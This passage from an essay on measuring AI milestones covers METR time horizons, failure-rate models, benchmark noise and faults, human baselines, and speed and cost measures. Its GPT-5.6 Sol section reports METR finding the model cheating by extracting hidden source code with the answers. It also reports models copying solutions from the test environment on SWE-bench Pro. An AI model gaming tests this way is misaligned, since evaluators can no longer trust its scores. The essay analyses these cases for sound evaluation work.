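At a 99% success rate, the two methods' estimates of task length differ by a factor of nearly 40. Both are estimates because METR had too few tasks at either length to measure a failure rate of one in a hundred. The four-minute estimate assumes a constant rate of failure, which already fits poorly at 80%. For 27-minute tasks, that assumption implies 94% success, while METR's curve gives 80%.

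The seven-second figure comes from extending a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths into a region where a tiny change in slope greatly changes the estimate. It is also hard to believe, because the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rounds to 100% on Kwa and colleagues' shortest tasks, which take people 1 to 30 seconds. But those are single-step tasks, some of them multiple-choice, so they don't show that a model would be 99% reliable in a more complicated setting.

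METR derives the 27-minute 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a system gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the system's 80% horizon can fall.

### Does the chance of failure change during a task?

A plausible mechanism for Ord's model is that a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ruins the whole, so longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. On long tasks, the people in METR's study did better than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) This may be because people go back and correct their mistakes, or because the data mix people of different abilities.

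In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate rise or fall, and found that it falls for leading models and falls faster for people.

Zhao argues that this curve can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have a half-life of 10 hours, each with a constant failure rate. At 10 hours, almost all successes come from the easier tasks, and the overall success rate is about 25%. At 20 hours it is 12.5%. With a single constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, from 25% to about 6%. The failure rate in the mixture seems to fall only because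 almost all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated runs provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the runs are independent and the mixture is the same at every length. The task length at which four out of four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate falls during a task, that length should be even shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which that length is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

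Zhao's tests point the same way for the five strongest models on the older task suite. On the newer suite, the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people had actually timed. None of the main tests shows clear evidence of a falling rate. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. The tests also can't show whether a system makes more mistakes as it goes along or whether the tasks' difficulty for AI grows faster than their length in human time.

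The failures might come from the difficulty of the task as a whole rather than from accumulated mistakes. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating. Whether the system succeeds depends on its strength relative to that difficulty, with some luck involved. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t), which is METR's curve with β equal to 1. The post claims that this fits the data about as well as Ord's original model. Better error-checking should help if mistakes accumulate, but if the task is too hard, the system needs more skill.

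To find out which is right, researchers have to vary the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in more than 10,000 runs on computer-generated tasks. Of three simple descriptions, a geometric decline fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In a geometric decline, each extra unit of length multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, as in Ord's original model. In the other eight combinations, the AI model was nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the AI model, so a single half-life for a model would be misleading even where the decline is geometric.

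### Small errors and sudden jumps

A constant failure rate makes long tasks very sensitive to small errors. If a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed independently, the chance of completing it is the success rate per step raised to the power of 100:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

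If a system's success rate per step rose from 95% to 99.9%, an increase of less than five percentage points, it could go from almost always failing an all-or-nothing test of a task with many steps to usually passing it.

Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to score at all, scores stay near zero as models get larger, then rise sharply. If each correct digit earns partial credit, the same answers show steady improvement.

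Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training loss fell below a certain point, even with continuous scores. The eight abrupt failures in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* are also hard to explain by compounding, since repeatedly multiplying the same success rate produces a smooth decline with length.

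A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice, because someone who needs the correct sum has no use for an answer with most of its digits right. But it would be a mistake to infer from the jump that the underlying skill had suddenly changed, or from a score near zero that the ability was a long way off. The score per step is more useful for forecasting because it shows progress while the overall score is still close to zero.

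The jump also looks less sudden if we count errors instead of successes. To raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 10% to 90%, a system must cut its error rate per step from 2.3% to about 0.1%. That is a 22-fold reduction, or about four and a half halvings. If the error rate halved every seven months, the reduction would take about two and a half years.

A system can also become more reliable on long tasks by correcting its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%. Kwa and colleagues saw some improvement of this kind in samples of failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

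### Readings near the end of the task suite

A 50% horizon is easiest to estimate when a system fails most of the tasks beyond it, but the best systems now solve too many of METR's longest tasks for that. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which slightly changes what it is estimating. By February, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated too. Since May, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was still the latest model on the tracker in mid-August.

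With so few long tasks, the result depends more on how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalised steep slopes and so made the curves slightly too flat. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 in the table above predate the correction, so the true gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is probably somewhat smaller.

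A bigger problem is that failing very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on these tasks, so it has to flatten when a model occasionally fails them. METR tested the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If a milestone required a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the model would pass only because it had failed some short tasks.

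Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Of the curves METR tested, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With that curve, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so reporting it separately would not help us tell whether one model is more reliable than another.

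METR's alternative fitting methods mostly raise the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that it is already about ten times too high, because METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Because the estimates differ this much, a milestone at 80% needs to specify the fitting method as well as the success rate.

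The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

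#### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

Scoring rules can matter even more than this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

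| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is nearly six years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

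Each rule measures something slightly different. If the claim is that the model can do the work as instructed, an attempt in which it steals the answer shouldn't count as a success. But a model that cheated might also have succeeded honestly, so the standard rule may understate its ability and could cause a safety test to miss a dangerous capability.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol reaches METR's one-month milestone of 167 working hours depends on how cheating is counted. It would fall far short under the standard rule and pass comfortably if cheating counted as success. If the cheating attempts are left out, the estimate is below the milestone, but the interval runs from less than two days' work to far more than 167 hours.

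## How far can noise, faulty questions and human baselines shift a score?

Few scoring decisions matter as much as how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But ordinary measurement errors are often larger than one or two points, which can be enough to decide whether a system passes a fixed threshold.

### Noise

Suppose a system can answer 87% of all the questions a test might have contained, and the threshold is 90%. The testers give it 100 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true rate:

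standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For our system, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100) = 0.034, or 3.4 points. Since the threshold is only 3 points above the true rate, the system will get 90 or more answers right about 23% of the time. If its developer runs five independent tests and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.766⁵, or about 74%.

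A larger test reduces both figures:

| Questions per run | Standard error | Chance that one run passes | Chance that the best of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 23% | 74% |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.2% | 1% |

Noise can also hide a capability. A system with a true rate of 93% will score below 90% on about 9% of 100-question tests. If the test is meant to trigger a safeguard, using the best of several runs is the more cautious choice.

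Miller recommends reporting the standard error with every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so a score of 90% on 100 questions has an interval of about 84% to 96%. This shows that the test can't distinguish an 87% system from a 90% one. A stricter milestone could require the whole interval to be at or above 90%, which would take a score of 95% on a test of 100 questions, or about 92% on a test of 1,000.

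This formula is least reliable for small tests and very high scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars tend to be much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a system gets 100 out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a system with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

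#### Running the same questions again

The 74% figure assumes that each run uses new questions or that all questions are equally hard for the system. If the developer repeats the same 100 questions, an unusually easy set will raise the score on every run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs of the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

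Wang also uses a simple model of how a system's success rate varies between questions. It implies that prediction noise and data noise each contribute half of the variance, which is the square of the standard error. On that assumption, our 87% system has these approximate chances of reaching 90% on the same 100 questions:

| What the developer reports | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| One run | 23% |
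| The best of five runs | 53% |
| The average of five runs | 13% |

The average is the better choice for a public claim, but averaging five runs only reduces the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.6, and no number of runs on the same questions would bring it below 2.4. Running 500 different questions once would cost about as much as running 100 questions five times, and would reduce the standard error to 1.5.

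The developer also needs to decide in advance how many times to run the test. If it keeps testing our system on new sets of 100 questions until one score passes, it will need only about four sets on average.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

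These results partly support the even split in Wang's model. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points at that score, so prediction noise accounts for about half of the variance. For the stronger Devstral-2, run with the other harness, prediction noise accounts for only about a quarter.

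A developer can raise a score much further by allowing several attempts at each problem. DeepSWE-preview's best complete run scored 37.0%. The model scores 52.9% if a problem counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed. It would reach a milestone of solving 50% of problems only under the any-of-five rule. Models with the same peak score can also differ in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on business software, reports that two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one couldn't reproduce it consistently.

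#### Questions that resemble each other

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM, for example, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, making 2,500 questions. A model that misunderstands a problem in English will probably also get it wrong in French. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

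Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a larger effect with a small mathematics model. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between random draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. To correct for this, testers can multiply the standard error by

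√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of problems from each source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. With ten problems per template and Qiu's ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is 2.77. If the same correlation applied to our 87% system, its standard error would rise from 3.4 to 9.3 points, and its chance of passing would depend largely on which ten templates the testers picked.

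The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where problems from the same software project have a correlation of about 0.04. Drawing 40 problems from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

### Faulty questions

Adding questions reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the new questions are as faulty as the old ones. Three audits in 2026 found faults in large parts of well-known benchmarks:

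| Benchmark | How the auditors worked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 often failed | Serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | An automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, then AI agents and five engineers reviewed those separately | 200 broken tasks (27.4%) by the agents' review and 249 (34.1%) by the engineers' |
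| FrontierMath | Epoch AI followed an AI-assisted review with a human one | Errors in 42% of problems |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The 138 SWE-bench Verified problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Before releasing the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove this kind of fault.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro. Engineers found more broken tasks than a review by AI agents did, even though a researcher made the final decision in the agents' review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and that human review then raised the figure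 to 42%.

#### How can a system score 80.3% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no system could score above about 70%. But OpenAI counts four kinds of task as broken, and systems can pass many of them:

- The tests demand details that the task description doesn't mention. A system can pass by guessing the details or remembering the original code.
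- The description leaves out a requirement that a solver couldn't reasonably infer. A lucky guess or a memory of the code helps here too.
- The description is misleading. A system may fail because it follows the instructions, as in a task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes.

The agents' review found tests that check too little in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4%, or about 69. A system that passed only these tasks and the sound ones would have at most 561 passes by the agents' count and 551 by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% requires 587 passes, so the system must also have passed tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading: at least 26 by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

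The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history, which they found in the test environment. Models may also have memorised solutions, though OpenAI found less evidence of this on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

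We can use the 30% estimate to work out what the score shows about the sound tasks:

score = 0.7 × pass rate on sound tasks + 0.3 × pass rate on broken tasks

A system could score 80.3% by passing every sound task and 34% of the broken ones, or by passing every broken task and 72% of the sound ones. The first system would be much better at programming. To reach 90%, even a system that passes every sound task must pass two thirds of the broken ones. Reaching a threshold near the top of this benchmark therefore depends heavily on the tasks that measure programming ability least well.

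#### Faults that audits miss

The audits may have missed many of the faults that inflate scores. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it would tend to miss tests that accept bad ones, because models would usually pass those. The filter for SWE-bench Pro used successful attempts too, but it still relied in part on records of failures.

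A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task required letting users register without an email address, but every test supplied one, so a solution that didn't allow this could still pass. Tests for another task required a bug that the project later fixed, so a correct solution would fail. The audit is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers because Claude may have misjudged some tasks, but a random sample can reveal faults in tasks that systems usually pass. One reader who audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

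One flawed benchmark can also distort an index that combines several. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, although the model hadn't changed, and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. If the milestone had been 70 points on this index, GPT-5.5 would have reached it because Artificial Analysis replaced a test.

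#### What happens when someone corrects the test?

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects posts about AI, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A claim that one model is better than another could therefore still hold, but the date on which a model first passed a threshold could change, so a forecast about FrontierMath needs to name the version.

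Removing faulty questions also makes a test smaller. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from 50 problems to 43. Two of those are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. For a system that truly solves 90% of such problems, the standard error would be 4.7 points. The corrected test is more valid, but it's too small to reliably distinguish a system at 90% from one at 95%.

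### Human baselines

A "human level" threshold requires testing people, and their scores depend on who takes the test and how the testers combine the results. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest in which eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts, had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions with internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is far behind current models, attempted the same questions.

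| Contestant | Score | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% | About 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | 8 |

The combined score counts a question as solved if at least one team solved it, so whether o4-mini was above human level depends on which human score we use. Its lead over the average team was less than one question. Epoch thinks the average is somewhat too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. It also thinks the combined score is too high, because it gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model only one.

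Epoch then adjusted the results because the contest had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. The same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it had scored 19%, so Epoch's preferred baseline of 30% to 50% is only a rough guess. The teams might also have done better with more time, since the contest allowed less than 12 minutes per question and survey respondents had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch also held the contest before correcting the benchmark, so some of the 23 questions may have been faulty.

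#### Average people and combined people

ARC Prize also gives two very different human figures for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The average test-taker scored 60%, yet every task was solved by at least two people. These can easily both be true, because if ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, there is a 99.8% chance that at least two will succeed. The second figure shows that every puzzle is within human ability, which helps to check that the test is fair. But it doesn't require any one person to score 100%, so a system that scores 80% could be well above the average person and still fall short of the "human" score of 100%.

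Expert baselines also depend on who counts as an expert. MMLU, a multiple-choice test released in 2020, covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Its usual expert figure is 89.8%, compared with 34.5% for online workers without special training. No group of experts took the whole test. The expert figure is an estimate based on 95th-percentile human scores on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as the American medical licensing exam, and on educated guesses where no such data was available. A system that scores 90% has therefore passed an estimate of what a different top performer in each subject would get.

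GPQA's creators did test experts on its very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question.

AI developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The creators chose these questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, which raises those experts' score to about 81%. OpenAI later recruited a different group of experts with doctorates, who scored about 70% on the same questions. A system that scores 75% would therefore beat OpenAI's experts but not the original group. OpenAI's group is the fairer comparison because its answers did not affect which questions were chosen.

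#### What Google DeepMind proposes

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives an AI system a percentile on each of ten mental faculties. The system and the human sample would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, which is meant to make human comparisons more consistent.

The framework would also address some of the faults the benchmark audits found. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to be private, so that systems can't have seen them in training, and independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. Their proposal depends on benchmarks that don't exist yet for several faculties, including attention and social cognition.

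Equal access to tools for people and AI systems is hard to arrange. Burnell and colleagues want to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, but psychologists usually restrict the tools people can use. A memory test would mean little if the system could look things up and the people couldn't. The FrontierMath results suggest that testers would also have to match the number of attempts and decide how much time to allow.

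The size of the human sample limits how precise a percentile can be. If a system is truly at the 50th percentile, the standard error is 5 points with a sample of 100 people and 1.6 points with 1,000. At the 99th percentile, a sample of 100 contains only about one person better than the system, so one unusually good participant could change the result.

Noise becomes a bigger problem if a milestone requires a system to beat the median person on all ten faculties. Suppose the system really is above the median on each one, by enough to have a 90% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it would miss the milestone nearly two times out of three despite having the required abilities.

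## What do speed and cost thresholds show?

An accuracy score doesn't show how long a system took or how much it cost to run. Milestones that include speed or cost usually use latency (the delay before an answer), throughput (the amount of work done per hour) or cost per completed task. Cost per completed task is total spending divided by the number of successes, so it includes the money spent on failures.

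A system can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose a company rents a server for $12 an hour to run an AI model that repairs software bugs. The server can handle one job at a time, or ten at once with each job taking longer. The company can also limit how long the model reasons, which makes it faster but less reliable.

| Setting | Latency | Attempts per hour | Success rate | Repairs per hour | Cost per repair |
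|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job at a time | 10 minutes | 6 | 50% | 3 | $4 |
| Ten jobs at once | 25 minutes | 24 | 50% | 12 | $1 |
| Ten at once, short reasoning | 10 minutes | 60 | 10% | 6 | $2 |

Running ten jobs at once quadruples throughput and cuts the cost to a quarter, but each answer takes two and a half times as long. If a milestone required an answer within 15 minutes, the company would pass with one job at a time and fail with ten, using the same model. Short reasoning gives the most attempts per hour but only half as many repairs as full reasoning.

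The costs change again if someone has to check every attempt. At $5 a check, a repair costs $14 when jobs run one at a time, $11 when ten run at once, and $52 with short reasoning. Short reasoning costs the most because the company pays for ten checks to get one good repair.

### Why does speed count toward superintelligence?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. He distinguishes it from a system that thinks better than people do. Speed alone could make a large difference, because most intellectual work is limited by time. A mind that worked 10,000 times as fast as a person would do 80,000 hours of thinking, or about 40 working years, in an eight-hour day.

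Bostrom's definition keeps the quality of the work the same and changes only the speed. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than any person, but it can't do the rest of what a human intellect can. Passing a speed threshold is therefore evidence of superintelligence only if the system also passes a demanding test of what it can do.

"Much faster" is also imprecise, but forecasters have sometimes given a number, such as the 30-fold speed in the definition of a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that this speed is measured by how long the AI takes to finish a task, not how fast it writes or "thinks". An AI that writes 30 times as fast as a programmer but needs 60 drafts to the programmer's one takes longer to finish.

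### Do reaction times mean anything in a machine?

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the speed part of their AGI score into ten simple tests worth 1% each, such as copying text for 60 seconds, saying which of two numbers is larger, or closing browser tabs with a mouse. A system earns the 1% if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

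GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned their 3% for reading, writing and arithmetic. They failed the other seven tests largely for different reasons. GPT-4 couldn't work with images or sound, while GPT-5 could but was slow. The scoring is all-or-nothing, so a system that writes slightly faster than the average adult gets the same 1% as one that writes a thousand times faster. These tests can show that a system has reached human speed, but they can't measure how far the system exceeds it.

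Psychologists use such tests partly because people with quick reactions tend to do somewhat better on other mental tests. A person's reaction time also depends mostly on the person, while a language model's depends heavily on whoever runs it. In the bug-repair example, the company more than doubled the latency by putting more jobs on the same server. Faster chips would reduce the latency without changing the model's answers.

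A language model often does better on hard problems when it reasons for longer, so making it faster may even make it less able. A company could raise a model's speed score by switching off the reasoning that earns points elsewhere. If slowness were the only reason for GPT-5's seven zeros, faster hardware could raise its AGI score from 57% to 64% without giving it any new ability.

The tests are more convincing evidence for the narrower claim that a system can keep up with people in practice. A voice assistant that pauses for ten seconds before every reply is hard to talk to, even if its replies are clever. But the delay depends on the product, including its servers and settings, and could change overnight.

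### How much does faster coding speed up research?

A high speed in one activity doesn't carry over to the whole job. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 50 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding 30 times as fast, those 50 hours shrink to 1.7, but the other 50 remain. The project now takes 51.7 hours, so it is only 1.9 times as fast. The general formula is known in computing as Amdahl's law:

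overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that the activity used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become.

| Coding's share of the work | Speed-up if coding is 30 times as fast | Speed-up if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 23 times | 100 times |

If coding is half the work, a threshold set at a 30-fold speed-up in coding represents almost as much overall gain as one set at an infinite speed-up. Whether coding's share is 50% or 90% makes a much bigger difference, but that share is hard to measure. A researcher who plans the next experiment while waiting an hour for a program to run could count that hour as coding or as planning.

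The formula also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. Researchers might gain more than it predicts if they reorganise that work, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of planning one carefully. They might gain less if faster coding makes extra work for somebody else.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected this kind of loss in AI research. They guessed that an AI at the level of the best humans on RE-Bench might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that a shortage of computing power could limit the resulting speedup in algorithmic progress to 15%. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024, so overall progress would be only about 7.5% faster.

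### What happened when programmers got faster?

Two studies have tracked whether the gain in writing code carries over to later stages of software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

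The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
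| Releases (numbered versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

AI tools would meet a milestone of doubling programmers' output if output were measured in commits or pull requests, but not if it were measured in projects or releases. They would far exceed it in lines of code, but that measure is the furthest from a finished program.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. For an elasticity of 0.25, and with equal weights for simplicity, the standard formula is:

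output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. That ceiling is well below the twofold limit in the research example because effort at the next stage stays fixed here, whereas under Amdahl's law people can spend the hours they save on the rest of the job.

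Counting releases is also imperfect because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the 1.3 may be too low. But usage data don't suggest that the count missed a large increase. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

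#### A company that aimed for twice the output

GitHub's public data miss most software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

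The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

It's less clear that AI doubled the output. The 2.09 figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company in the same period. To separate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the output of 564 developers with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

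Latency, however, increased. After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from the first commit to the final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Work was waiting for reviewers because the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

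Whether the work got cheaper depends on which costs we count. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. But if an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, the total cost per pull request would have fallen from about $710 (at 21.2 pull requests a month) to about $360 (at 44.3), even with the $856 included. A milestone based only on the cost of AI tools would miss this improvement and show a large deterioration instead.

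### Can AI remove the bottlenecks too?

AI can also speed up the other half of the work, which raises the limit set by Amdahl's law. In the 100-hour project, making coding 30 times as fast gave an overall speed-up of 1.9, and even instant coding would give only 2. If AI also makes the remaining work three times as fast, the project takes 18.3 hours, a speed-up of about 5.5. If AI makes all the work 30 times as fast, the overall speed-up is also 30.

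The software company had already started to do this. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
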